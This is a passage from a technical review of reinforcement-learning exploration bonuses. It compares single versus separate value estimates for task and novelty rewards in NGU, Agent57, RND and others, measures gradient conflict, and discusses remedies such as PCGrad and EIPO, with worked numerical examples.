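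After 150 million frames, the single-network agent's exploiting policy struggled to collect the coin, and it did worse as the researchers increased the largest β. The exploiting policy of the agent with separate networks was far less sensitive to β.

The single network has to represent values of very different sizes. As a rough calculation, suppose every new square gives a bonus of 1 before weighting. At γ = 0.99, visiting 200 new squares is worth about 87 before weighting, 26 at β = 0.3 and 260 at β = 3, while the coin is never worth more than 1. The squashing function described earlier narrows the gap, but the network still has to output about 4 for the exploratory policy at β = 0.3, or 15 at β = 3, and at most 0.4 for the exploiting policy. A 3% error in the output of 15 is larger than the coin's entire value on the same scale.

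This failure probably came from value interference, in which learning the exploratory policies' values made the shared network worse at estimating the value of the coin. A changed objective can't explain the failure because the exploiting policy's objective contains no bonus. Separate networks keep the intrinsic values out of the network that the exploiting policy uses.

Separate value estimates helped here because the agent also had a policy that ignored the bonus. The result doesn't carry over directly to an agent like RND, which has only one policy and trains it on the mixed reward. In this room, that policy would correspond to one of the exploratory policies, which should avoid the coin even with perfect value estimates.

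The researchers attribute the failure to the difference in scale, but they also say it wouldn't occur if the episode continued after the agent took the coin. Both policies could then start by collecting the coin. The values would still differ greatly in size, so scale can't be the whole explanation. The other cause is that taking the coin ends the episode, which is good for one policy and bad for the other. An experiment with a coin that doesn't end the episode would separate the two causes, but the researchers only argue the point and don't report such an experiment.

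### Ten Atari games

The researchers also tested separate networks on ten difficult Atari games, with three seeds for most agents and six for the full Agent57. They scaled scores so that random play is 0 and average human play is 1, and capped them at 1. Agent57 averaged 100% of the human level. Without separate networks, its average fell by more than 20%.

The table gives uncapped mean scores for six of the games. Agent57 differs from NGU with separate networks mainly in having a controller that chooses which of the 32 policies to run in each episode.

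| Game | Average human | NGU, one network | NGU, separate networks | Agent57, one network | Agent57, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Surround* | 6.5 | −9.3 | 9.8 | −7.6 | 9.5 |
| *Solaris* | 12,327 | 7,254 | 44,771 | 43,964 | 44,200 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 | 1,747 | 3,249 | 2,228 | 2,624 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,464 | 15,334 | 15,195 | 2,980 | 18,756 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 19,094 | 11,540 | 7,620 | 9,352 |
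| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 100,314 | 63,953 | 43,823 | 79,716 |

The clearest improvement was in *Surround*, where two players try to trap each other. A random player scores −10 and a perfect one scores 10. Plain NGU was about as bad as random play, and NGU with separate networks was nearly perfect. The researchers give two explanations, and in both, exploration and scoring require opposite actions. They compare the game to the random coin, because a player who traps the opponent gets a point but returns to the starting position, while one who keeps wandering sees new positions. In notes on their videos, they suggest instead that the exploratory policy loses points on purpose to start afresh.

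*Surround* also accounts for much of the average gain. With the cap applied to the mean scores in the paper's appendix, Agent57 loses about 18.5 percentage points without separate networks, slightly less than the paper reports. Of this, 8.5 points come from *Surround*, 5.2 from *Pitfall!*, 3.7 from *Private Eye* and 1.1 from *Freeway*. The other six games contribute nothing because both versions reach the human level.

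Plain NGU, which uses one network, scored higher than the version with separate networks in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, although *Agent57* describes separation as a general improvement that does not hurt performance in any of the ten games. With only three seeds, these differences may be due to chance. Plain NGU's standard deviation in *Montezuma's Revenge* was 12,628, about two-thirds of its mean. In *Private Eye*, scores varied by about 26,000 with separate networks but very little with one.

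The gain in *Solaris* is also hard to interpret. NGU improved sixfold with separate networks, but Agent57 did equally well without them. Doubling the length of the training sequences raised Agent57's score in this game from 17,254 to 44,200, so differences in sequence length might explain some of NGU's improvement too.

### One maze and two hundred mazes

Yuan and colleagues compared a critic trained on the summed rewards with a two-head critic in *Procgen-Maze*, a set of computer-generated mazes where the agent gets a reward only for reaching the goal. They used PPO with several intrinsic rewards and trained for 25 million steps. One version used the same maze in every episode, and the other used 200 different mazes.

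In the single maze, PPO without a bonus never found the goal. Agents trained on the summed rewards reached it occasionally, and those with two heads did much better. Having two heads mattered less with 200 mazes, some of which are easy because the goal is near the start. PPO without a bonus reached the goal in these mazes about half the time. According to the main text, all the agents with intrinsic rewards beat this baseline, but the figure caption describes the difference as not significant.

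The single-maze result is the best evidence that two heads on a shared trunk can help an agent trained on one mixed objective. But the description of the experiment omits the number of seeds and whether the intrinsic return continued into the next episode. If it continued only for the two-head agents, the two groups also had different objectives, because only the single-head agents would lose future novelty bonuses by reaching the goal. With the discount factor listed for these runs, γ = 0.999, even a tiny bonus could then give the single-head agents a higher return for wandering than for reaching the goal.

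### Newer comparisons

Many recent agents estimate the two rewards separately by default. *TABX* (2026), a simulator for training teams of agents in battles, includes an RND agent that adds separately computed advantages. *Adventurer* (2025), which introduces another novelty bonus, does the same because separation makes the bonus easier to adjust. That is a good practical reason even if the separate estimates are no more accurate.

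*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* compares the two designs, though in image generators rather than exploring agents. The critic shared most of its network across three predicted rewards: how well the image matches the text, how much people would like it, and whether it contains the requested objects in the right arrangement. Separate heads led to better results on all three than a single head. These rewards all assess the finished image, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one reward fades as the agent learns or gives the agent an incentive to avoid finishing.

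*Q-OIL* (2026) is closer to the problem of a distracting bonus. It trains agents with the help of a person who sometimes takes over, and adds a bonus at the states where this happens. A task critic learns only from the task reward. An optimistic critic learns from the target

r_E + bonus + γ × (task critic's value of the next state)

Because the last term contains no bonus, the bonus doesn't spread to earlier states as it does with a single critic. If the bonus is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, for example, a single critic can add 0.45 to the value of the state one step earlier and about 0.17 to that of a state ten steps earlier. In a grid world, the single critic overestimated the values of all the visited states, and its policy got stuck. With two critics, the values rose towards the goal.

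This benefit is large, but separation alone didn't produce it. The two-critic agent counts only the immediate bonus, which in RND's terms means an intrinsic discount factor of zero, while the single-critic agent also counts future bonuses. The two agents therefore have different objectives as well as different critics. As in the RND experiments, the second estimate was useful because it let the designers treat the two rewards differently.

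### When splitting makes learning worse

MacGlashan and colleagues tested separate value heads on eight simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. They kept soft actor-critic's published settings and gave each part of the task reward, such as forward progress or the penalty for falling, its own head. Soft actor-critic also rewards the agent for acting unpredictably, and they gave this reward a separate head too.

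The simplest version with two value estimates did worse than a single estimate. The researchers then took all the estimates from whichever copy of the critic had the lower total, and used CAGrad, which adjusts the combined gradient to help whichever loss is improving least. With both changes, the average score was slightly higher than with a single estimate, but the scores were more spread out.

The results also varied by task. In a walking task with obstacles, the version with both changes did much better than a single estimate. In a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the version without CAGrad did worse than all the others. The researchers traced this to episodes that rarely ended early, which led to large value errors and severe gradient conflicts between the heads, a learning problem that the single estimate didn't have.

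Unlike a novelty bonus, these rewards were all parts of the designer's task, and most stayed the same throughout training. The experiment still shows that separate heads don't automatically reduce interference and can help or hurt, depending on the details of the algorithm.

### Why the results differ

RND found no benefit from using two heads, while Agent57 found a large benefit from using two networks. The difference may be partly because two heads still share a trunk, but the maze and image-generator experiments both found a benefit from separate heads alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game where RND's second head didn't help, NGU also scored higher with one network than with two.

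The relationship between the rewards may matter more.

| Experiment | What the researchers split | Sizes of the returns | What the two rewards favour | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Heads | Kept similar by rescaling | Often the same actions | None, or slightly harmful |
| NGU in random coin | Networks | Very different at large β | Opposite actions near the coin | Large benefit for the exploiting policy |
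| NGU in *Surround* | Networks | Not compared | Probably opposite actions | From almost random to almost perfect play |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent needs keys to reach new rooms, and picking them up also earns points. Burda and colleagues trained some agents on the game using only a novelty reward, and in the best setting, four of five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point. A critic that mixes up task value and novelty value may do little harm in a game like this, because the same action is often best for both. In the random coin room, the same error can lead the exploiting policy away from the coin.

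This explanation fits the results but remains untested. The experiments also use different algorithms. RND learns from its latest experience with one policy, while NGU learns from stored experience for 32 policies. A better test would vary β in the random coin room for agents with one head, two heads and two networks, once with a coin that ends the episode and once with a coin that doesn't. If opposite actions are the main cause, separation should help much less when the coin doesn't end the episode, even at large β.

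### Parameter count and normalisation

A second head adds very few parameters, but a second network of the same design doubles the total. *Agent57* doesn't compare its two networks with a single network of twice the size. The researchers attribute the failure in the random coin room to one network needing "more flexible representations" as β grows, and a larger single network might provide some of that flexibility. It would still have only one optimiser state for both rewards, so the comparison would also help show which advantage of two networks matters, the flexibility or the separate optimiser states.

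*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) includes a control for the number of parameters. It trains one policy on several versions of an environment and gives the critic a head for each version, instead of one for each reward. In a pole-balancing task with two strengths of gravity, a shared critic learned a value between the two correct ones, while separate heads learned a different value for each. The control is an agent that has all the extra heads but sends every sample to the same one, so it has as many parameters as the multi-head agent but no separation. Another agent has a shared critic plus one adjustable number for each version of the environment. This recovers only part of the benefit, so the correction has to vary with the state.

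The same controls would be useful for intrinsic rewards, although the results may not transfer. In the pole-balancing task, the heads receive information about which gravity applies, whereas splitting rewards gives an agent no extra information about its environment. A single critic trained on both rewards has a well-defined target, the mixed return, even if it is hard to learn.

Normalisation can be just as misleading. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trains a walking robot with an arm, using separate critics for walking, arm movements and footstep timing. It normalises each critic's advantages before adding them, which changes how much each reward counts and may give extra weight to the relatively sparse footstep rewards.

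If such a robot does better than one with a single critic, the new reward weights could be the reason. A fair comparison would either leave out the separate normalisation or retune the single critic's reward weights to match. The RND comparison avoids this problem because RND adds the two advantages without normalising each one.

### Separate estimates as a diagnostic

Separate estimates can help the designer find out what is going wrong, even when they don't improve learning. MacGlashan and colleagues used them to find several problems that a single estimate would have hidden.

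In the spacecraft task, the researchers compared each reward's predicted return with the return the agent received. Most predictions were accurate, but the prediction for a successful landing stayed flat near the end of the episode when it should have changed. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the agent couldn't tell how soon the reward would come. When they added an observation for how long the spacecraft had been still, the predictions improved markedly.

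They also noticed that the agent sometimes predicted a positive return from crashing, even though the crash reward is never positive. Capping this estimate at zero made the predictions easier to interpret but didn't improve the policy.

To find out which rewards drive the agent's decisions, they used the influence measure described earlier. For an agent with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, the influence of reward i is proportional to

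‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖ = ‖∇ₐ(wᵢQᵢ)‖

Here ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, wᵢ is the reward's weight, and Q₋ᵢ is the total value without reward i. The two sides are equal because removing reward i from the total removes exactly wᵢQᵢ. The researchers usually divide each reward's influence by the sum for all rewards to get a percentage.

In one episode of the walking task with obstacles, forward progress had more influence than the penalty for falling except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and, later, when it could no longer move forward. In the second case, the penalty made it prefer to stand still. In the spacecraft task, the landing reward had almost no influence early in training, while rewards for staying upright and moving towards the landing pad remained influential throughout. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent might rely too much on these helper rewards.

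The influence measure gives the size of each slope but not its direction, so a designer looking for conflicts between the two rewards has to compare the directions too. Suppose the extrinsic slope is +0.1 and the weighted intrinsic slope is −0.4. The influences are 20% and 80%, and the agent changes its action in the direction that lowers task value. If the intrinsic slope were +0.4, the percentages would be the same, but both slopes would move the action in the same direction.

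The measure also requires action values, which PPO agents such as RND don't learn. Designers of these agents can instead compare each action's extrinsic and intrinsic advantages. However, MacGlashan and colleagues warn that value estimates are less closely linked to decisions in methods that update the policy with actual returns.

Detecting a conflict doesn't resolve it, because the agent still acts on the weighted sum. The estimates helped the researchers decide what to change, but the researchers had to devise the fixes themselves. In the spacecraft task, the predictions improved only after they added an observation. In the walking task, the robot made faster early progress only after they reduced the penalty for falling at the start of training.

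With a novelty bonus, the right change may not be obvious even when the estimates are accurate. If the extrinsic estimate is close to zero and the intrinsic estimate is large, the agent may have learned to earn the task reward but be pursuing novelty instead, in which case the designer should reduce β. Or it may never have found the task reward, and reducing β would weaken its main incentive to explore.

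## Measurements of gradient conflict in shared networks

In the earlier shared-trunk example, training the intrinsic estimate temporarily made the extrinsic one worse. Researchers can look for such interference in real networks by comparing the gradients of two objectives. They have done this for robot tasks, navigation and language-model skills, but rarely for an extrinsic and an intrinsic reward.

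### What cosine similarity measures

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The cosine of the angle between two gradients ranges from −1 to 1. A small step along one objective's gradient also improves the other objective if the cosine is positive, worsens it if the cosine is negative, and hardly affects it if the gradients are at right angles and the cosine is zero. In the earlier example of policy-gradient conflict, g_E = (1, 0) and g_I = (−2, 1), so the cosine is −2/√5, or about −0.89.

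The cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the mixed update lowers the task return. The update lowers it only if β‖g_I‖ × |cos| is larger than ‖g_E‖. In the example, these are 2β and 1, so the threshold is again β = 0.5.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), on training language models, derives a formula for the cosine between the policy gradients of a true reward and a substitute reward on the same samples:

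cos = AᵀKÂ / (√(AᵀKA) √(ÂᵀKÂ))

A and Â list the samples' advantages under the two rewards. Each entry of K is the inner product of two samples' log-probability gradients, so it measures how much making one sample more likely also makes the other more likely.

The same algebra applies to extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Suppose one sample has an extrinsic advantage of 1 and an intrinsic advantage of 0, and a second sample has the reverse. If the samples' log-probability gradients have length 1, the cosine between the extrinsic and intrinsic gradients equals the inner product of those two vectors, which could be −0.5 or +0.5. Shared parameters can therefore make the two rewards' gradients conflict or align even when no action has extrinsic and intrinsic advantages of opposite sign.

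### An added reward in a water maze

*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) comes closest to measuring gradient conflict for an exploration bonus. In the original Morris water maze, a mouse swims in a pool of opaque water until it finds a hidden platform. In the simulated version, an agent in a square room has 200 steps to find an invisible platform, which gives a reward of 1. In the main version of the task, the agent's only landmark is a small poster on one wall.

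The researchers trained agents with PPO and tested two added rewards. The first was at most 0.0015 per step for being close to the platform. The second was 0.01 for each new cell the agent entered in a 5×5 grid, with the count restarting every episode. The researchers chose these amounts so that an agent navigating normally would earn at most about 0.1 in added reward per episode.

They computed the gradient for a batch of 1,600 steps, then deleted the rewards for reaching the platform and computed it again. The cosine between the two gradients was negative for most levels of performance, and it fell as the number of platform rewards in the batch rose.

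However, this doesn't show that the bonus opposed the task. The agent had a single critic, whose predictions still included the deleted rewards. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.9 just before the agent reaches the platform. With the platform reward, the TD error is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, and the last step becomes more likely. Without it, the error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the same step becomes less likely. The two gradients would conflict even if the bonus were zero. Liu and Borisyuk point out that deleting the rewards lowers returns below the critic's predictions, and that this gap grows as the agent improves.

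The exploration bonus helped agents learn faster early in training, although it didn't significantly improve their final performance. The proximity reward affected learning differently, but its cosines were about the same, so a designer could not have used the cosine to choose between the two rewards.

Liu and Borisyuk also gave agents side tasks that involved predictions instead of rewards, such as naming the wall they were facing. They measured the gradients from these tasks more cleanly, comparing them with the main gradient from separate batches of 25,600 steps. Most cosine similarities were slightly above zero. The tasks in which the agent chose between categories still improved the final policies, though they slowed early learning. Liu and Borisyuk concluded that cosine similarity didn't predict which tasks were useful.

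This makes sense because gradients describe only the effect of the next small step. They don't capture the benefit of a side task that teaches the network features it can use thousands of updates later.

### Few direct measurements exist

Very few papers directly measure the angle between extrinsic and intrinsic policy gradients. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses this angle to design a reward but doesn't report its size. The agent trains only on an intrinsic reward, a weighted sum of events such as eating an apple or touching poison. The algorithm adjusts the weights to align the intrinsic policy gradient more closely with the extrinsic one.

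In one 5×5 grid world, the agent gets a task reward for eating but can't eat when it is thirsty. Drinking earns no task reward, but the algorithm gave it about as much weight as eating. The algorithm learned faster than four alternatives, including plain PPO and a count bonus, in all five environments. The researchers show that the losses for the two rewards followed similar curves during training, as evidence that the gradients had become aligned. This is weak evidence, because two losses can rise and fall together while their gradients point in different directions.

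Separate value estimates would make gradient conflict easy to measure properly, because an agent with two value heads already computes an extrinsic and an intrinsic advantage for each action. Researchers could compute a policy gradient from each advantage and compare the two, without deleting any rewards. They could also compare the gradients of the two value losses to measure interference in the critic's trunk. They would need a baseline, such as the cosine between gradients for the same reward from two batches, because noise alone can make two estimates of the same gradient look unrelated.

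### Reasoning and tool use in language models

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) included a baseline in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*. They studied language models that answer questions by alternating between reasoning and calling a tool, such as a search engine. The model gets one reward, for a correct final answer. Tokens are the small pieces of text a model writes one at a time. For each question, they sampled 16 attempts and computed separate gradients for the reasoning tokens and the tool-use tokens.

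Within the same attempt, the reasoning and tool-use gradients were nearly at right angles. Gradients for the same kind of token from different attempts were much better aligned. The second comparison is needed because unrelated directions in a network with billions of parameters are almost always nearly at right angles, so the first result alone could have been noise.

Li and colleagues argue that joint training forces the model into a compromise that is bad for both skills, but orthogonal gradients don't imply such a conflict. If the reasoning gradient g_r and the tool-use gradient g_a are orthogonal, the inner product of g_r with g_r + g_a is ‖g_r‖², the same as for a step along g_r alone. To a first approximation, adding the tool-use gradient therefore doesn't reduce the improvement in reasoning. It does so only if something limits the total size of the step, as gradient clipping does,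 or if the step is large enough for the approximation to fail.

The researchers also looked for interference in the models' answers. They trained some versions of a model on only one kind of token and others on both, then estimated how often each version answered each question correctly. For most questions, training on both kinds together raised the log-odds of a correct answer by less than the sum of the gains from training on each alone.

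The interaction can also be negative without interference. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, training on either skill alone raises this to 80%, and joint training raises it to 90%. The log-odds rise by about 2.8 for each skill alone and by 3.6 for both. The interaction is the joint rise minus the sum of the separate rises, or about −2, even though the jointly trained model is the most accurate of the four. Li and colleagues found negative interactions mainly on questions that each skill could solve alone, where this kind of overlap is most likely.

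Their stronger evidence comes from separating the parameters. They froze the original model and added two small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, one for reasoning tokens and one for tool-use tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Shared parameters | Adapters with learned mixing | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base, questions | 30.3 | 32.5 | 40.5 |
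| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, questions | 35.0 | 40.2 | 41.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, questions | 44.3 | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, questions | 48.0 | 47.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, database queries | 71.6 | 69.2 | 73.1 |

The gain from separate adapters ranged from about 10 points to less than 2, and it was largest where the shared-parameter model was weakest. Extra capacity doesn't explain the gain, because a single adapter with the same total rank (a measure of adapter size) did about as well as the shared-parameter model. The two adapters came close to the performance of two entirely separate models. Given the same search results, the model with separate adapters still answered more questions correctly than the shared-parameter model, so its reasoning had improved as well as its searching.

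Besides changing the gradients, separating the adapters makes the model use different weights for each kind of token when it answers, which may help even if joint training causes no interference.

The study examines two skills that serve a single reward. Its two gradients come from different tokens with the same advantage. Extrinsic and intrinsic gradients instead come from the same actions with different advantages, so one can make an action more likely while the other makes it less likely. The study supports the general idea that separating parameters can help, but it doesn't show how often a novelty bonus works against the task.

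### Separating the policy from the critic

Researchers have more evidence about another kind of interference, between an agent's policy and its critic. Sharing a network involves the same trade-off between useful shared features and interference as it does for two value heads. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, introduced a method, phasic policy gradient (PPG), that uses separate networks and alternates between two phases:

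1. In the policy phase, PPO trains the policy network, and the value loss trains the value network.
2. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network learns to predict values through an extra head, which gives it useful features. A penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were before the phase.

PPG needed much less experience to learn than a well-tuned PPO agent with a shared network in nearly all of 16 computer-generated games. Part of the gain may have come from training the value function more on each batch, which PPG also allows.

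The researchers also tried a single network that blocked the value gradient from reaching the shared layers during the policy phase. It did almost as well as two networks, which suggests that most of the benefit doesn't require the extra parameters, and that a designer can protect one objective by controlling when the other's gradient reaches the shared layers.

In *DNA*, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) identify noise as a reason for the interference. In three Atari games, the noise in a single-sample policy gradient was about 220 times as large as the true gradient, compared with 17.5 times for the value gradient.

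They first showed the effect of such noise on a simpler problem, learning sin(5x) and cos(5x) from noisy examples. As they increased the noise in the sine examples, a network with two heads eventually got worse at the cosine too. Two separate networks with the same total number of parameters didn't. The cosine examples were no noisier than before, so the damage must have come through the shared layers. The effect didn't appear in shallower networks.

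An intrinsic value loss could harm an extrinsic head in the same way if novelty returns are much noisier than task returns. This could happen even if the two gradients don't conflict on average, so an average cosine of zero doesn't rule out interference.

Given these noise figures, a cosine measurement needs a same-reward baseline. In a batch of 2,048 samples, the noise in the policy gradient would still be about 4.9 times as long as the true gradient. The gradients from two such batches for the same reward would have an expected cosine of only about 1/(1 + 4.9²), or 0.04. Raising it to 0.9 would take about 440,000 samples per batch.

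Aitchison and Sweetser's agent, DNA (dual network architecture), has separate policy and value networks. It trains the policy network on larger batches than the value network. It also uses different values of λ, the weight in generalised advantage estimation, to compute the policy's advantages and the value network's targets. After each round, a distillation step trains the policy network to reproduce the value network's predictions without changing the policy's action probabilities much. The appendix to *DNA* gives scores on Atari-5, a weighted average over five games that correlates well with the median score on all 57.

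| Agent | Atari-5 score |
|---|---|
| DNA | 252 |
| Without distillation | 226 |
| Same batch size for policy and value | 195 |
| Same λ for policy and value | 191 |
| Basic PPO, one network | 81 |

Basic PPO also lacks DNA's other changes and has fewer parameters, so the gap between 252 and 81 doesn't measure what separation adds. DNA's median score on all 57 games was 207, compared with 155 for a tuned PPO agent with about as many parameters. No version in the table combines DNA's other features with a single network, so the effect of separation alone remains uncertain.

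In an agent with two value estimates, gradients from the two rewards still update some of the same parameters even when the policy is separated from the critic. The table shows where this happens.

| Layout | Policy and value gradients | Extrinsic and intrinsic value gradients | Extrinsic and intrinsic policy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with a policy head and two value heads | Share a trunk | Share a trunk | Share the policy |
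| A policy network and a value network with two heads | Separate | Share a trunk | Share the policy |
| A policy network and two value networks | Separate | Separate | Share the policy |

Agent57 uses separate networks, which remove the conflict in the middle column, though it has no separate policy network. No layout removes the conflict in the last column.

### Projecting out the conflict

A designer can also leave the network shared and change the gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a method called PCGrad for networks that learn several tasks. If two gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

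g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

It does the same for g₂, using the original g₁, and adds the results. If the cosine isn't negative, it leaves both gradients alone.

For g_E = (1, 0) and g_I = (−2, 1), the inner product is −2. Projecting the intrinsic gradient gives (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). Projecting the extrinsic gradient gives (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4). A designer who cares only about the task could project only the intrinsic gradient. The table shows how each return changes for a small step of size α at β = 1.

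| Method | Update direction | Extrinsic return | Intrinsic return | Mixed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −α | +3α | +2α |
| Project the intrinsic gradient only | (1, 1) | +α | −α | 0 |
| Project both (PCGrad) | (0.2, 1.4) | +0.2α | +α | +1.2α |

Projecting only the intrinsic gradient raises the task return as much as training on the task alone would. Projecting both gradients, as PCGrad does, achieves only a fifth of that gain because it treats the two objectives as equally important. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad reduces both to zero and learning stalls, but training still follows the task gradient if only the intrinsic one is projected.

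A single agent trained with PCGrad learned all of a group of 10 simulated robot-arm tasks and about 70% of a group of 50. Agents that shared a network but didn't use PCGrad learned less than half of each group. Separate agents for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but they needed millions more steps of experience.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues expect gradient conflict to do harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the objective curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other more. Conflict alone isn't harmful in their view, because the plain sum of the gradients is the right direction for improving the total. In tests with two robot tasks, conflict and a large difference in gradient length usually occurred together before the agent had learned the second task, and this became less common once it started to learn it.

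*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduced CAGrad, notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and works best when it projects the gradients in random order. It takes this to suggest that removing the conflicting part of a gradient "might not be always correct". In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Kurin, De Palma and colleagues found that, with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, simply adding the losses did as well as PCGrad-like methods or better in both supervised and reinforcement learning. They suggest that the specialised methods may work partly as regularisation. If so, an improvement from projection doesn't prove that gradient conflict was the problem.

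### When the task gradient is small

One-sided projection protects the task only as well as the agent can estimate the task gradient. At a task optimum, the true task gradient is zero, so projection removes nothing from the bonus gradient. With exact gradients this would hardly matter, because a small step along the bonus gradient would move the policy off the optimum, the task gradient would become nonzero, and projection would block further movement in that direction.

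Projection protects the task gradient much less when gradients are noisy. In the earlier calculation for a batch of 2,048 samples, the noise in the estimated task gradient was 4.9 times as long as the true gradient. At that noise level, if the intrinsic gradient points exactly against the true task gradient and the noise is unrelated to either, projection removes only about 4% of the opposing gradient, because the estimate is mostly noise. If the true gradient is ten times smaller and the noise stays the same, projection removes only about 0.04%.

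The task gradient can also be small because the agent has almost stopped doing the task. Suppose the agent reaches a goal worth 1 with probability p, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of reaching it. The gradient of the task return is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999 or 0.001. An agent that nearly always wanders therefore has as weak a task gradient as one that nearly always reaches the goal, and in both cases noise can easily hide the direction that projection is supposed to protect.

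## Trials of methods that limit the added reward's hold on the policy

Separate value estimates leave the agent's objective unchanged. Other methods change the objective by adjusting the weight of the bonus during training, or train separate policies for exploration and for the task.

### Bonuses across the Atari games

Researchers had mostly judged exploration bonuses by scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* and a few other games where rewards are rare. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested popular bonuses on the full set of Atari games. They added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, which learns action values. They compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes a random one.

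The bonuses raised scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* but gave no meaningful gain over ε-greedy exploration elsewhere. The bonuses that did best in that game often did worse than ε-greedy in games where exploration is easy, even after the researchers tuned their settings for those games. In the hard games, training for 1 billion frames instead of 200 million didn't help any of the methods. Taïga and colleagues suggest that recent gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* may come more from architecture changes than from better exploration. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), had found no significant gain even in that game.

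*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) reports a similar trade-off across 57 Atari games. Its method uses no bonus and repeats each random action for several steps. Agents with novelty bonuses often beat it in the hard games but did much worse in the rest. Rainbow's median score was 1.73 with a pseudo-count bonus and 2.03 without it, on a scale where average human play is 1.

These studies show that a bonus can cost the agent task reward, but not whether it changed the best policy or only slowed learning.

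### A constraint on the task return

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, respond to this finding with a method called extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO). They want the agent to maximise the mixed return, but only among policies that do as well as possible on the task:

maximise J_mix(π) subject to J_E(π) = the best achievable J_E

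Here J_E(π) is the expected task return of policy π and J_mix(π) is its expected mixed return. Under this constraint, the bonus can only affect the choice between policies that are equally good at the task.

The agent doesn't know the best achievable task return, so EIPO trains a second policy for the task and uses its return instead. It also replaces the strict constraint with a penalty for falling short, weighted by a multiplier α:

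J_mix(π_mix) + α[J_E(π_mix) − J_E(π_task)]

For the mixed policy, this amounts to training on (1 + α)r_E plus the weighted bonus. Raising α therefore has the same effect on its best policy as lowering β. The algorithm adjusts α by comparing the two policies' task returns, with a step size η:

α ← α − η[J_E(π_mix) − J_E(π_task)]

If the mixed policy collects less task reward than the task policy, α rises and the bonus has less weight. If it collects more, exploration seems to be helping, and α falls.

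In the wandering example, γ is 0.99, the bonus is 0.02 per step, and the goal is worth 1 and ten steps away. Wandering is now best for the mixed policy only while α is below 1, because 0.02 must exceed 0.01 × (1 + α). EIPO starts with α at 0.5, so the mixed policy wanders at first and collects no task reward. A task policy that has learned to reach the goal has a return of about 0.90, so α rises. Once α passes 1, going to the goal is best for the mixed policy too.

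### Two policies that take turns

EIPO alternates between two stages.

1. The task policy collects experience, and the algorithm uses it to update the mixed policy. This stage ends when the combined objective above stops rising, and the algorithm then updates α.
2. The mixed policy collects experience, and the algorithm uses it to update the task policy. This stage ends when the same objective stops falling.

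Performance was worse when Chen and colleagues switched stages at every iteration. They suspect that neither policy had enough time to train. Each policy learns from the other's experience, so the method also assumes that the two stay similar and uses PPO's clipping to keep updates small.

In the second stage, the algorithm scores each step by the following quantity, which plays the role of an advantage:

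αr_E + γV_mix(s′) − V_mix(s)

V_mix is the mixed policy's value for the mixed reward. Over a whole episode, the last two terms telescope as they do in potential-based shaping, so an exact calculation would leave the task policy's objective unchanged. But the algorithm uses an approximation that ignores how changing the policy affects which states the agent reaches later, so the terms don't cancel.

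Suppose a step earns no task reward and leads from a state worth 1.5 to a state worth 2, where both values come entirely from novelty. The score is 0.99 × 2 − 1.5 = +0.48, so the task policy becomes more likely to take this step. The task policy can therefore pick up exploratory behaviour from the mixed policy. This may help it find rewards, but it means the task policy doesn't learn from task reward alone. The first stage partly corrects for this by also training the task policy on its own experience, using only the task reward.

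The two policies and their value functions share their lower layers, so updating one policy could damage the other. Chen and colleagues also use that extra training to guard against this, by giving the policy that collects the experience its own training objective in each stage.

EIPO's two value functions also differ from RND's two heads. One estimates the task policy's task return, and the other estimates the mixed policy's mixed return. Because they evaluate different policies, their sum isn't useful.

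### The corridor and the 61 games

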